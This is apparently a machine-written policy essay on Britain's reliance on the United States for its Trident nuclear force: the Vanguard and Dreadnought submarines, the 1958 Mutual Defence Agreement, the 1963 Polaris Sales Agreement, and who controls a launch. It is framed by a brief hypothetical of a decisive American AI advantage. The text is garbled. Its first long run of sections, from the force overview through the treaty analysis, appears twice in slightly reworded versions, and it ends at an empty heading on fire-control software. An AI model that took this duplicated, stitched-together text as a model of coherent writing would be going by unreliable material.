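# Britain's dependence on the United States for Trident, and what a decisive American AI advantage would change

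## Britain's Trident force and the agreements that supply it

Trident is the United Kingdom's only nuclear weapon system. In British use, the name covers the submarines and warheads that Britain builds and the American Trident II D5 ballistic missile, which the submarines fire from under water. The United States Navy carries the same missile in its own submarines. In the 1990s, Trident replaced an older force armed with Polaris, also an American missile. Since 1969, the Royal Navy has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times, a practice it calls continuous at-sea deterrence.

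A British prime minister can order a launch without outside input. But the missiles were made in the United States and must return there every few years for maintenance by their manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). People arguing about whether the force is independent often confuse control over launch with reliance on American supply. In February 2026 an MP told the Commons that Britain needs American approval to launch Trident, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. Sixteen months earlier, Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior Ministry of Defence official, had told peers the opposite, describing the force as under the prime minister's "complete political control" (House of Lords International Agreements Committee, *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024).

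Pitt-Rashid was talking about operational independence, which is the ability to order and carry out a launch without another state's permission or help at the time. Supply dependence is the need for another state's missiles, parts, servicing or data to keep the force usable over months and years. A country can be operationally independent and supply-dependent at the same time, which is roughly how the British government describes its own position. This caused little concern while nobody in London seriously doubted American goodwill. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy told the government to prepare for a worst case in which Europe could no longer rely on American support in a crisis.

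### The submarines and what they carry

The force consists of four Vanguard-class submarines, out of nine in the whole navy, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Royal Navy* (2026). Each is about 150 metres long and has a crew of 135, according to the UK Government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. While one is on patrol, the others are in maintenance, in training or getting ready to take over. They sail from Faslane, near Glasgow. The navy stores the warheads at Coulport, a few miles away on Loch Long, and fits them to the missiles there. The missiles come from a stock at Kings Bay, Georgia, which the British and American navies share.

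In 2021 the government stopped publishing the numbers of deployed missiles and warheads, so how much a submarine carries on patrol is no longer public. It also raised its limit on the total stockpile to 260 warheads, dropping an earlier plan to come down to 180. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) reported both changes. Each Vanguard has 16 launch tubes, but the Arms Control Association gives a maximum of eight missiles aboard as of 2019, and the government's 2010 defence review had set a ceiling of 40 warheads per boat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates the stockpile at about 225 warheads, about 120 of them available for use.

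Britain is also the only one of the five officially recognised nuclear weapon states with a single nuclear weapon system, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. It retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998. France has nuclear-armed aircraft as well as submarines, and the United States has submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. If something went wrong with the Trident II D5 missile, Britain would have no other nuclear weapon to rely on.

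HMS Vanguard made her first patrol with Trident in December 1994, and she and her sisters will have served well over thirty-five years by the time they have all retired. Four larger submarines of over 17,000 tons, Dreadnought, Valiant, Warspite and King George VI, will replace them. The Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026) describes the latest phase, which should take the first boat through sea trials and into service in the early 2030s. A ministry spokesperson told Janes that the £8.4 billion had always been in the programme's forecast. In the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Royal Navy*, a minister gave the full budget as £31 billion plus a £10 billion reserve.

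The Dreadnought submarines, on which the government is spending tens of billions of pounds, will also carry the Trident II D5. They will therefore prolong Britain's dependence on the American missile, however great that dependence is.

### What the force must do in order to deter

A nuclear force of this kind deters by threatening retaliation, so it has to work after an enemy has struck first. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Some of the weapons have to survive the attack, and an order to fire, or a standing instruction that takes its place, has to reach the crew. The missiles then have to launch, fly properly, get past any defences, and do more damage than the attacker would accept for what it hoped to gain. British planners long judged whether the damage would be sufficient by whether the force could destroy Moscow.

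Because every link has to hold, the chances multiply. If each of five links has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These numbers are illustrative, and a 59% chance of losing one's capital ought to deter almost anybody. But with only one submarine on patrol, the chance of retaliation falls to around zero if an enemy finds that boat or if its missiles share a hidden fault. The enemy's beliefs matter as much as the hardware, because the threat deters only an enemy who believes it. The force also has to stay credible for decades, because an enemy who can see it running down can wait until it is no longer a threat.

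A decisive AI advantage would be a lead in AI large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for much the same thing, and says it is "not at all clear" that one will be possible. The leading state would have to beat other countries' second-strike forces, reducing the harm it could expect from retaliation to below a disastrous level. No state can do this today. If the United States managed it, Britain would be in an odd position, because the United States services its missiles.

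### Who makes and keeps up each part

Some parts of Britain's Trident force are American and others are British. The table lists them in the order they are used in a launch, roughly from the hull outwards. Most of the American entries come from the equipment list in the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the treaty under which Britain buys the missile system. The entry on launch tubes also draws on Strategic Systems Programs' *Polaris Sales Agreement*, an account by the US Navy office that runs the missile programme. The fire-control system consists of the computers and software aboard the submarine that prepare the missiles for launch and load their target data. The aeroshell is the shell that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere.

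| Part | Designer | Maker | Owner | Who services it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | Britain, with some American reactor technology | Britain, at Barrow-in-Furness | Britain | Britain |
| Launch tubes | United States for Vanguard; both countries for Dreadnought | United States for Vanguard; both countries for Dreadnought | Britain | Britain, with American parts and technical help |
| Fire-control system | United States | United States | Britain | Britain, with American parts and documents |
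| Missile | United States | United States (Lockheed Martin) | Britain has bought a share of a common stock | United States |
| Aeroshell | United States | United States | Britain, by purchase | Britain, along with the warhead |
| Warhead | Britain, on a design close to an American one | Britain, with some American parts | Britain | Britain |
| Communications | Britain, for the national firing chain | Mainly Britain | Britain | Britain |
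| Targeting | Britain for national plans; NATO and American staffs for NATO plans | British planners; their need for American data is in dispute | Britain | Not public |

Some of the British entries also draw on American technology or design. Pitt-Rashid told the peers that the Dreadnoughts would make "great use of US technology", though the design and the reactor vessel are British. The government calls its warheads "sovereign-designed", while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UK's Nuclear Inventory* (2025) describes the current one, Holbrook, as based on the American W76. Both descriptions can be true if a sovereign design can include some copying.

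The missile differs from everything else in the table because Britain has never made one of this kind and has no plant to overhaul one. Britain could in principle maintain a submarine or a warhead by itself, though badly and at great expense.

### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

Two treaties govern this trade. The Mutual Defence Agreement covers the nuclear side: information about weapon design, submarine reactors and their fuel, and non-nuclear parts for warheads. It forbids either country to give the other a complete weapon. The two countries signed it in July 1958, shortly after Britain had tested a thermonuclear bomb. It made an exception to American law, which otherwise barred sharing nuclear secrets with other countries.

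Article I of the treaty, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), makes the exchange conditional, even though under the treaty's terms each government "will" communicate information and "will" transfer materials. A transfer goes ahead only if the government making it determines that cooperation will promote its own defence and security and poses no unreasonable risk to them. Both countries must also belong to an arrangement for their mutual defence and contribute substantially to it. In practice that arrangement is NATO, so an American departure would put the basis of the exchange in doubt.

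Other articles weaken the obligation further. Cooperation must follow each country's laws, which gives Congress a say. Each government shares weapon design information only when it judges that the other needs it. Under Article IV, neither government warrants that what it sends is accurate, complete or fit for any particular use. An American administration that withheld warhead parts because it said sending them no longer served American security could reasonably argue that it had not breached the agreement. The United States has used similar discretion before. When Britain paused nuclear testing in the 1960s, the Americans withdrew all but basic technical support, according to an internal Ministry of Defence minute from 1987, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024).

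Ending the treaty outright is harder than withholding things under it. Article XII keeps the treaty in force until both governments agree to terminate it, except for Article II, on the exchange of information. Either government can end Article II without the other's consent by giving a year's notice before a fixed term expires. The first term was ten years, and each one since has been five. Counting from the treaty's entry into force on 4 August 1958, the present term would end in August 2028, so Washington would have to give notice by August 2027 or wait another five years. Ministers were told in the 1987 minute that either party could end the whole agreement on one year's notice, but the text does not support so broad a reading.

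Until recently, an American president could have ended the legal basis for supplying materials and equipment by declining to sign an extension, without either government formally terminating the agreement. Article III bis, a later addition that covers these transfers, had an expiry date that the two governments had to keep extending, more recently every ten years. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), signed in Washington in July 2024, removed the expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout the article. It took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, nine days after Donald Trump won his second presidential election.

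The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* presents the change as securing continued cooperation. The amendment does remove the risk that the agreement will lapse through inaction, but it only slightly rewords Article I and keeps its condition, so each government still judges its own transfers. The old expiry date brought the treaty back before Parliament at intervals, and now only a fresh amendment will. Pitt-Rashid at first called changes of this sort "housekeeping", then withdrew the word under questioning. In the same session, he conceded that more material flows into Britain than out of it, and that on balance the Americans subsidise the British programme.

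### The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963

The Polaris Sales Agreement covers the missile and most of the equipment around it, and here the American obligation is much stronger. Under Article III the United States "shall provide" missiles, equipment and services in whatever quantities Britain "may from time to time require". No clause allows the United States to consider its own security first. The required supplies and services include missiles and their guidance capsules, launching gear, fire control, navigation and test equipment, training, and the use of American missile ranges. The United States must also provide enough spare parts for "continued maintenance". Britain provides the submarines and the warheads.

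The provisions on quality require the United States to build British missiles to the same documentation and standards as its own, and to inspect them in the same way. A British officer may watch the inspections. If an item later proves defective, the United States must use its "best endeavors" to have it corrected or replaced. Britain also has a right to the technical documents it needs to make items for maintenance and repair, but this right is much narrower than a licence to produce the missile.

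The agreement gives Britain weaker guarantees on practical details. The two governments' project officers have to agree configurations and delivery timetables, so an unwilling United States could delay supply without refusing it. It owes Britain maintenance and overhaul, for which the missiles regularly return to America, only "to the extent required and available". Article XIV forbids Britain to give anyone other than its own officials, nationals and firms access to the missiles or their documentation without American consent, so Britain would need Washington's permission to have French engineers help maintain them, for example.

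Britain and the United States extended the 1963 treaty to the Trident I missile in 1980. The United States then decided to develop the larger Trident II, and in March 1982 Britain asked to switch so that the two navies would have the same weapon. The notes of 19 October 1982, printed in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983), extended the treaty's references to Polaris to cover Trident II as well. Britain also agreed to contribute $116 million in 1982 dollars, adjusted for inflation, towards developing the missile, instead of the 5% surcharge on common contract prices it had paid for Polaris. The two countries have since designed a common missile compartment for the Dreadnoughts and the new American submarines, in general accordance with the same treaty.

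The agreement has no expiry date, no termination clause and no procedure for disputes. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but never ratified, a party may withdraw from a treaty without a termination clause only if the signatories meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must give at least twelve months' notice. American officials could argue that a sales agreement by its nature implies this right, and British officials would argue that it does not.

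### What Britain could do if Washington ignored the treaties

Britain would have very little legal recourse if the United States broke these agreements. A 2024 amendment to the Mutual Defence Agreement requires the two governments to settle disagreements through "mutual consultations without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". Under the same amendment, a country that receives information, material or equipment waives all claims arising from its use, except claims under a contract. Britain could not take a breach of the Polaris Sales Agreement to the International Court of Justice without American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

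Britain's remaining options are to protest or to withhold something in return. It could stop its payments, which it makes a quarter in advance into an American-run trust fund, but this would hurt Britain much more than the United States, which supplies it with only a few dozen missiles. The 1987 minute found that the United States had never depended significantly on Britain in nuclear matters, and that no British contribution could have served as a bargaining counter. It judged the American obligations on missiles to be "as tight as the UK could reasonably expect", but still warned that Washington might terminate if it thought its own interests were suffering. The minute is nearly forty years old and covers only nuclear matters, not bases or intelligence. It was also an internal paper, so its writer did not need to reassure the public.

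Chatham House says the Mutual Defence Agreement's clauses make it difficult to terminate, but that the United States could still ignore the agreement or threaten to. I give the second point more weight.

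## Britain's Trident force and the agreements that supply it

Trident is the United Kingdom's only nuclear weapon system. In Britain the name covers the whole force, which combines British-built submarines and warheads with an American submarine-launched ballistic missile, the Trident II D5. The United States Navy carries the same missile in its submarines. Trident replaced an older force in the 1990s that was armed with Polaris, also an American missile. Since 1969 the Royal Navy has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times, a practice it calls continuous at-sea deterrence.

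A British prime minister can order a launch without outside input. But Lockheed Martin makes the missiles in the United States, and they have to go back there every few years for the company to maintain them, according to Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025). Arguments about whether the force is independent often confuse control over launches with the supply and maintenance of missiles. In February 2026 an MP told the Commons that Britain needs American approval to launch Trident, in an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. But sixteen months earlier Joe Pitt-Rashid, a senior Ministry of Defence official, had told peers that the force was under the prime minister's "complete political control", according to the transcript in the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024).

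Pitt-Rashid was talking about operational independence, which is the ability to order and carry out a launch without another state's permission or help at the time. Supply dependence is the need for another state's missiles, parts, servicing or data to keep the force usable over months and years. A country can be both operationally independent and supply-dependent, and this is roughly how the British government describes its own position. That position caused little concern while few people in London doubted American goodwill. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy told the government to prepare for a worst case in which Europe could no longer rely on American support in a crisis.

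### The submarines and what they carry

Britain's Trident force consists of four Vanguard-class submarines, out of nine submarines in the whole navy, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Royal Navy* (2026). Each is about 150 metres long and has a crew of 135 (UK Government, *The UK's nuclear deterrent*). While one is on patrol, the others are in maintenance, in training or preparing to take over. They sail from Faslane, near Glasgow. The navy stores the warheads and fits them to the missiles a few miles away, at Coulport on Loch Long. The missiles come from a stock that the British and American navies share at Kings Bay, Georgia.

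How much a submarine carries on patrol is no longer public. Each Vanguard has 16 launch tubes, but the Arms Control Association gives a maximum of eight missiles aboard as of 2019, and the government's 2010 defence review set a ceiling of 40 warheads per boat. In 2021 the government stopped publishing the numbers of deployed missiles and warheads and raised its limit on the total stockpile to 260 warheads, dropping an earlier plan to reduce the stockpile to 180, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates the stockpile at about 225 warheads, with about 120 available for use.

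Britain is also the only one of the five official nuclear weapon states with a single weapon system, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. It gave up its last air-dropped bomb in 1998. France has submarines and aircraft, and the United States has submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. If something went wrong with the Trident II D5, Britain would have no other nuclear weapon system to use.

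HMS Vanguard made the first British patrol with Trident in December 1994, according to *Polaris Sales Agreement*, by Strategic Systems Programs, the US Navy office that runs the missile programme. Its class will be replaced by four larger submarines of over 17,000 tons each: Dreadnought, Valiant, Warspite and King George VI. The latest £8.4 billion phase should take the first of these through sea trials and into service early next decade, according to the Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026). A ministry spokesperson told Janes that this money was already in the programme's forecast. In the debate in Westminster Brief's *Royal Navy*, a minister gave the full budget as £31 billion plus a £10 billion reserve.

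The Dreadnought submarines will also carry the Trident II D5, so the government is spending tens of billions of pounds on boats that will prolong Britain's dependence on the American missile.

### What the force must do in order to deter

A nuclear force of this kind deters by threatening retaliation, so it has to work after an enemy has struck first. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. For this to work, some of the weapons have to survive the attack, and an order to fire, or a standing instruction in its place, has to reach the crew. The missiles then have to leave their tubes, fly properly, get past any defences, and do more damage than the attacker would accept for what it hoped to gain. British planners long measured this damage by whether the force could destroy Moscow, according to Davis (2015), in *The British Bomb and NATO*.

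Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. If five links each hold nine times in ten, the whole chain holds only about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These numbers are illustrative, and a 59% chance of losing its capital ought to deter almost any enemy. But with a single submarine on patrol, the chance of retaliation falls at once to around zero if an enemy finds that boat or if its missiles share a hidden fault. The enemy's beliefs matter as much as the hardware, because the threat deters only an enemy who believes it. The force also has to stay credible for decades, because an enemy who can see it running down can wait until it no longer works.

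A decisive AI advantage is a hypothetical lead in artificial intelligence large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call much the same thing a "decisive strategic advantage" and think it "not at all clear" that one will be possible. The leading state would have to be able to defeat other countries' second-strike forces well enough to keep the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. If the United States gained such an advantage, Britain would be in an odd position, because it relies on the same country to service its missiles.

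### Who makes and keeps up each part

Some parts of Britain's Trident force are American and some are British. The table lists them from the submarine outwards. Most of its American entries come from the equipment list in the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the treaty under which Britain buys the missile system. In the table, the fire-control system is the set of computers and software aboard the submarine that prepares the missiles for launch and loads their target data. The aeroshell is the shell that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere.

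| Part | Designer | Maker | Owner | Who services it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | Britain, with some American reactor technology | Britain, at Barrow-in-Furness | Britain | Britain |
| Launch tubes | United States for Vanguard; both countries for Dreadnought | United States for Vanguard; both countries for Dreadnought | Britain | Britain, with American parts and technical help |
| Fire-control system | United States | United States | Britain | Britain, with American parts and documents |
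| Missile | United States | United States (Lockheed Martin) | Britain has bought a share of a common stock | United States |
| Aeroshell | United States | United States | Britain, by purchase | Britain, along with the warhead |
| Warhead | Britain, on a design close to an American one | Britain, with some American parts | Britain | Britain |
| Communications | Britain, for the national firing chain | Mainly Britain | Britain | Britain |
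| Targeting | Britain for national plans; NATO and American staffs for NATO plans | British planners; their need for American data is in dispute | Britain | Not public |

Some of the British entries draw on American technology or design. Pitt-Rashid told the peers that the Dreadnoughts would make "great use of US technology", though the design and the reactor vessel are British. The government calls its warheads "sovereign-designed", while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UK's Nuclear Inventory* (2025) traces the current warhead, Holbrook, to the American W76. Both statements can be true, depending on how much a sovereign design can borrow.

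The missile would be harder for Britain to sustain alone than anything else in the table. Britain could in principle maintain a submarine or a warhead by itself, though badly and expensively, but it has never made a missile of this kind and has no plant to overhaul one.

### The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958

Two treaties govern the trade. The Mutual Defence Agreement covers the nuclear side: information about weapon design, submarine reactors and their fuel, and non-nuclear parts for warheads. It does not allow either country to give the other a complete weapon. The two governments signed the agreement in July 1958, shortly after Britain tested a thermonuclear bomb. It made an exception to American law, which otherwise barred sharing nuclear secrets with other countries.

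Article I of the *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) sets conditions on the commitments that each government "will" communicate information and "will" transfer materials. A transfer goes ahead only if the government making it determines that cooperation will promote its own defence and security and poses no unreasonable risk to them. The article also applies only while both countries belong to an arrangement for their mutual defence and contribute substantially to it. In practice that arrangement is NATO, so an American departure would put the basis of the whole exchange in doubt.

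Other articles weaken the obligation further. Cooperation must follow each side's own laws, which gives Congress a say. Each government shares weapon design information only when it judges that the other needs it. Under Article IV, neither government warrants that what it sends is accurate, complete or fit for any particular use. If an American administration withheld warhead parts because sending them no longer served American security, it could reasonably argue that it had breached no obligation. There is precedent for such discretion. When Britain paused nuclear testing in the 1960s, the Americans withdrew all but basic technical support, according to an air commodore's internal minute (Ministry of Defence, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987*, 2024).

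Ending the treaty outright is harder than withholding things under it. By Article XII it stays in force until both governments agree to terminate. The only exception is Article II, on the exchange of information. Either side can end that article alone, by giving a year's notice that takes effect when a fixed term runs out, and the terms have lasted five years each since the first ten. Counting from the treaty's entry into force on 4 August 1958, the present term would end in August 2028, so Washington would have to give notice by August 2027 or wait another five years. (The air commodore wrote that either party could end the whole agreement on one year's notice, which is a looser reading than the text supports.)

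Until recently the United States had a simpler way out. Article III bis, which was added later and covers materials and equipment, had an expiry date that the two governments had to keep extending, more recently every ten years. If an American president had declined to sign an extension, transfers of materials and parts would have lost their legal basis without either government formally withdrawing from the agreement. In July 2024 the two governments signed the UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), which removes the expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout the article. It took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*, nine days after Donald Trump won his second term.

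In the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, ministers presented the amendment as a way to secure continued cooperation, and it does remove the risk that the agreement will lapse through inaction. The condition in Article I remains, with slightly different wording, so each government still judges its own transfers. The old expiry date had brought the treaty back before Parliament at intervals, but now only another amendment will. Pitt-Rashid at first called the change "housekeeping", then withdrew the word under questioning. In the same session he conceded that more material flows into Britain than out of it, and that on balance the Americans subsidise the British programme.

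### The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963

The Polaris Sales Agreement covers the missile and most of the equipment around it, and it places a much stronger obligation on the United States. Under Article III, the United States "shall provide" missiles, equipment and services in such quantities as Britain "may from time to time require". No clause allows Washington to consider its own security first. The obligation covers missiles and their guidance capsules, launching gear, fire control, navigation, test equipment, training and the use of American missile ranges. The United States must also supply enough spare parts for "continued maintenance". Britain provides the submarines and the warheads.

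The United States must build British missiles to the same documentation and standards as its own, and inspect them in the same way. A British officer may watch the inspections. If an item later proves defective, the United States must use its "best endeavors" to have it corrected or replaced. Britain also has a right to the technical documents it needs to make items for maintenance and repair, but this is far from a licence to produce the missile.

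The agreement protects Britain less well in its practical details. The two governments' project officers have to agree configurations and delivery timetables, so an unwilling United States could delay without refusing. It owes maintenance and overhaul, the work for which the missiles go back to America, only "to the extent required and available". Under Article XIV, Britain needs American consent to give anyone other than its own officials, nationals and firms access to the missiles or their documentation. It would have to ask Washington, for example, before French engineers could help maintain them.

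The two governments first extended the treaty to the Trident I missile, in an exchange in 1980. The United States then decided to develop the larger Trident II, and in March 1982 Britain asked to switch so that the two navies would have the same weapon. The notes of 19 October 1982, in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1983), applied the 1963 text's references to Polaris to Trident II as well. Britain also agreed to contribute $116 million in 1982 dollars, adjusted for inflation, towards developing the missile, instead of the 5% surcharge on common contract prices it had paid for Polaris. The two countries have since designed a common missile compartment for the Dreadnoughts and the new American submarines. Strategic Systems Programs describes this work as being in general accordance with the same treaty.

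The agreement has no expiry date, no termination clause and no procedure for disputes. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but never ratified, sets a default rule for such treaties. A party may withdraw only if the signatories meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. American officials could argue that a sales agreement by its nature implies such a right, and British officials would argue that it does not.

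### What Britain could do if Washington ignored the treaties

Britain would have very little legal recourse if the United States broke these agreements. A 2024 amendment to the Mutual Defence Agreement requires the two governments to settle disagreements over it by consultation, "without recourse to any dispute settlement mechanisms". Under the amendment, a country that receives information, material or equipment also waives all claims arising from its use, except claims under a contract. Britain could not take a breach of the Polaris Sales Agreement to the International Court of Justice without American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

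Britain's remaining options are to protest or to withhold something in return. It could stop its payments, which under the 1963 terms go into an American-run trust fund a quarter in advance, but this would hurt the United States, as the supplier of a few dozen missiles, much less than it would hurt Britain. The air commodore wrote in 1987 that the United States had never depended on Britain in nuclear matters to any significant extent, and that no British contribution could have served as a bargaining counter. He judged the American obligations on missiles to be "as tight as the UK could reasonably expect", but still warned that Washington might terminate them if it thought its own interests were suffering. His minute is nearly forty years old and leaves out bases and intelligence, where Britain has more to offer, but it was an internal paper, so he did not have to reassure the public.

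Chatham House argues that the Mutual Defence Agreement is difficult to terminate, but that Washington could still ignore it or threaten to. An administration could therefore stop sending parts without terminating any agreement.

### The promise to NATO and the exception to it

In December 1962, after the United States had cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile on which Britain was relying, John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas. Kennedy offered Polaris missiles if Britain would assign its Polaris force to NATO and target it in line with NATO plans. Macmillan agreed that the force would defend the alliance in all circumstances "except where Her Majesty's Government may decide that supreme national interests are at stake". Article I of the Polaris Sales Agreement makes the sale subject to these understandings, so the commitment and the exception are both terms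 of the treaty. They have applied to Trident since 1982.

The text sets no test for what counts as a supreme national interest, and the British government alone decides. The Mutual Defence Agreement is more restrictive. Under Article V, a country may use what it receives only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries", with no exception for supreme national interests. Since 2024, that restriction would continue to apply even if the treaty ended. A prime minister facing nuclear attack is unlikely to consider Article V, but it could matter in a dispute over supply if the US government wanted grounds to say that Britain had broken the agreement.

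According to Davis, once Polaris entered service, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American, would consult the US president and then pass a request to fire to a British naval officer. That officer would consult the prime minister before letting the request reach the submarines, so a prime minister could block a NATO launch. Planners kept two sets of targets, one for NATO and one for Britain alone. In 2006 the Ministry of Defence restated that only the prime minister can authorise a launch, even as part of a NATO response.

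British governments have defended the arrangement by arguing that a second centre of decision complicates an enemy's calculations. The argument has always been slightly awkward, because it works only if Britain might fire when the United States would not. Davis calls it "inconceivable" that Britain would use Trident against American opposition, but this is a political judgement for which he offers little support. Neither the 1958 treaty nor the 1963 one requires American consent to a launch.

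## Operational independence: who can launch, and what a launch relies on

Even if Washington has no legal veto, Britain might be unable to fire without American help, because much of the equipment a launch uses is American. The debate is hard to follow partly because people use "independent" to mean several different things. At Prime Minister's Questions in 2026, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, told Keir Starmer that Britain had to choose between leasing new American missiles and building its own. The physicist Norman Dombey points out in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* that both men still spoke of Britain's "independent nuclear deterrent".

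### Three senses of independence

Operational independence concerns only the permission and help Britain would need at the time of a launch. A British submarine can be full of American machinery and still be operationally independent, as long as the machinery works without anyone in America having to act at that time. UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* defines the term in much the same way and contrasts it with Britain's long-term "structural" reliance on American technology.

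Independence of supply is the ability to make the weapon and keep it working without another state's help. The House of Commons Defence Committee (2006) called this "independence of acquisition", and observed that France had chosen it at a significantly higher cost to its defence budget, while Britain had settled for independence of operation. The French idea of independence requires both national production and national command. Kennedy offered Charles de Gaulle a deal similar to the one Macmillan got at Nassau. According to Dan Plesch's *A state in denial* (2008), de Gaulle turned it down in a January 1963 speech that also vetoed British membership of the Common Market, because he thought Britain had come under American control.

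Britain fails the French test, and serious defenders of Trident admit it. Sir Michael Quinlan, a former head of the Ministry of Defence and for decades its main thinker on deterrence, conceded that Britain has no independence of procurement and that the United States could, over some unspecified period, end Britain's status as a nuclear power.

Political freedom to act is a separate matter, meaning a government's ability to use the force, or to defy Washington on something else, when the United States is opposed. Britain abandoned its invasion of Suez in 1956 under American economic pressure, although its troops and aircraft needed no American permission to fight. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament makes a similar complaint about Trident in *We need an independent defence policy*, arguing that the nuclear link leaves prime ministers unable to stand up to American presidents.

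In 2005 the defence secretary, John Reid, said that Britain could target and use its deterrent "without the approval of any other country". Plesch, an academic at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London and the most persistent critic of that claim, replied that the important question is whether Britain could use it if the United States disapproved. Both men could be right, because Reid was describing only operational independence and Plesch's question also covers supply and politics.

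### The launch order, step by step

The best public account of the launch chain is in *United Kingdom* (2019) by Rear Admiral John Gower, who commanded two submarines and was later the senior ministry official responsible for nuclear command and control. He used only public information, and he admires the system, which he helped to run. He describes a launch roughly as follows.

1. The prime minister raises the submarine's readiness. In peacetime the missiles have no targets loaded and the boat is at several days' notice to fire, so this would normally come first. No American has to agree to it or do anything.

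2. Officials brief the prime minister on the options. Military officers can advise on whether an option is feasible but have no formal role in the decision, which Gower says is unlike the practice of any other nuclear state. The options may rest on American data that British planners received earlier.

3. The prime minister decides. In a crisis he or she may also have named deputies, who could take the decision if the prime minister were dead. NATO's governing council can ask for a launch, and the prime minister can refuse. American consent is not needed for either a national or a NATO launch.

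4. Staff draft the firing message. It contains designators that identify the chosen targets to the weapon system on board, the date and time of launch, and any special instructions. The prime minister authenticates it at one of several secure sites, the main one being deep under the Ministry of Defence in Whitehall. From then on two authenticated operators handle it at every stage. The codes are British.

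5. The message goes out by several radio routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating nuclear attack on Britain. The core of this network is exclusively national, according to Gower. The submarine does not reply, because a transmission could give away its position.

6. Two officers on board, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode the message. The crew then load the targets. They do this with the American-made fire-control system, which has to work but which they operate themselves.

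7. The submarine moves to a safe launch position and comes to launch depth. Its navigation system passes its exact position to each missile. Expanding gas pushes the missile out of the tube and through the surface, where the first of its three rocket motors ignites. Most of the equipment in this step is American and all of it has to work, but nobody outside the submarine takes part.

8. Above the atmosphere, the missile's guidance system takes a sighting on the stars and corrects its course. It takes another near the target, and then releases the warheads one by one. Neither London nor Washington can call the missile back, redirect it or destroy it by remote command.

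No step in the chain therefore requires American consent, but once the message has been decoded, the launch relies mostly on American equipment. Plesch himself accepts that the chain of command from the prime minister to the submarine captains "does not involve the Americans".

The United States once had a real veto over nuclear missiles based in Britain. From 1958 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles under a dual-key system, in which both countries had to agree to a launch. Earlier, under a wartime agreement of 1943, the United States had needed the British prime minister's approval before it dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

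### The letters of last resort

An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by destroying London before the prime minister could send an order. To guard against this, each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each Trident submarine, saying what to do if an attack has wiped out the British government. Only the prime minister knows what the letters say. A captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks shows that such an attack has probably happened.

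This arrangement is the strongest public reason to think that no American code exists. Many nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that open only with the right code sent from outside. Gower says that British Trident has none, either physical or electronic, because of the last-resort policy. Under that policy, a captain may need to launch when no government exists to send a code. For the same reason, each submarine must sail with all the information it needs to strike a wide range of possible enemies.

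A code held in Washington would defeat the policy just as a code held in London would, because Washington might also be in ruins or the US government might refuse to release the code. It is hard to believe that British planners, who deliberately left out a lock of their own, would have accepted an American one. Without locks, however, only procedure and the need for several people to cooperate prevent a crew from firing without orders.

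One claim seems to contradict this. The Ferret's *Westminster ‘lied’ on Trident independence* describes a later report by Plesch, who claims the newest British firing system needs a unique authorisation code, the "intent word", before a warhead can detonate. The United States supplies the hardware and software for it. If someone in America had to send the intent word at the time of launch, Britain would have no operational independence.

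The British intent word is probably a safety signal, although the government has published too little to confirm it. American weapon designers have long used a distinctive electrical signal to distinguish a deliberate firing from an accident, such as a lightning strike or a fire that sends stray current through the warhead. The weapon system generates this signal during a normal launch, and it does not have to be secret. The claim is therefore good evidence that Britain relies on American parts inside the warhead, but poor evidence that the United States can veto a launch.

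### Fire-control software

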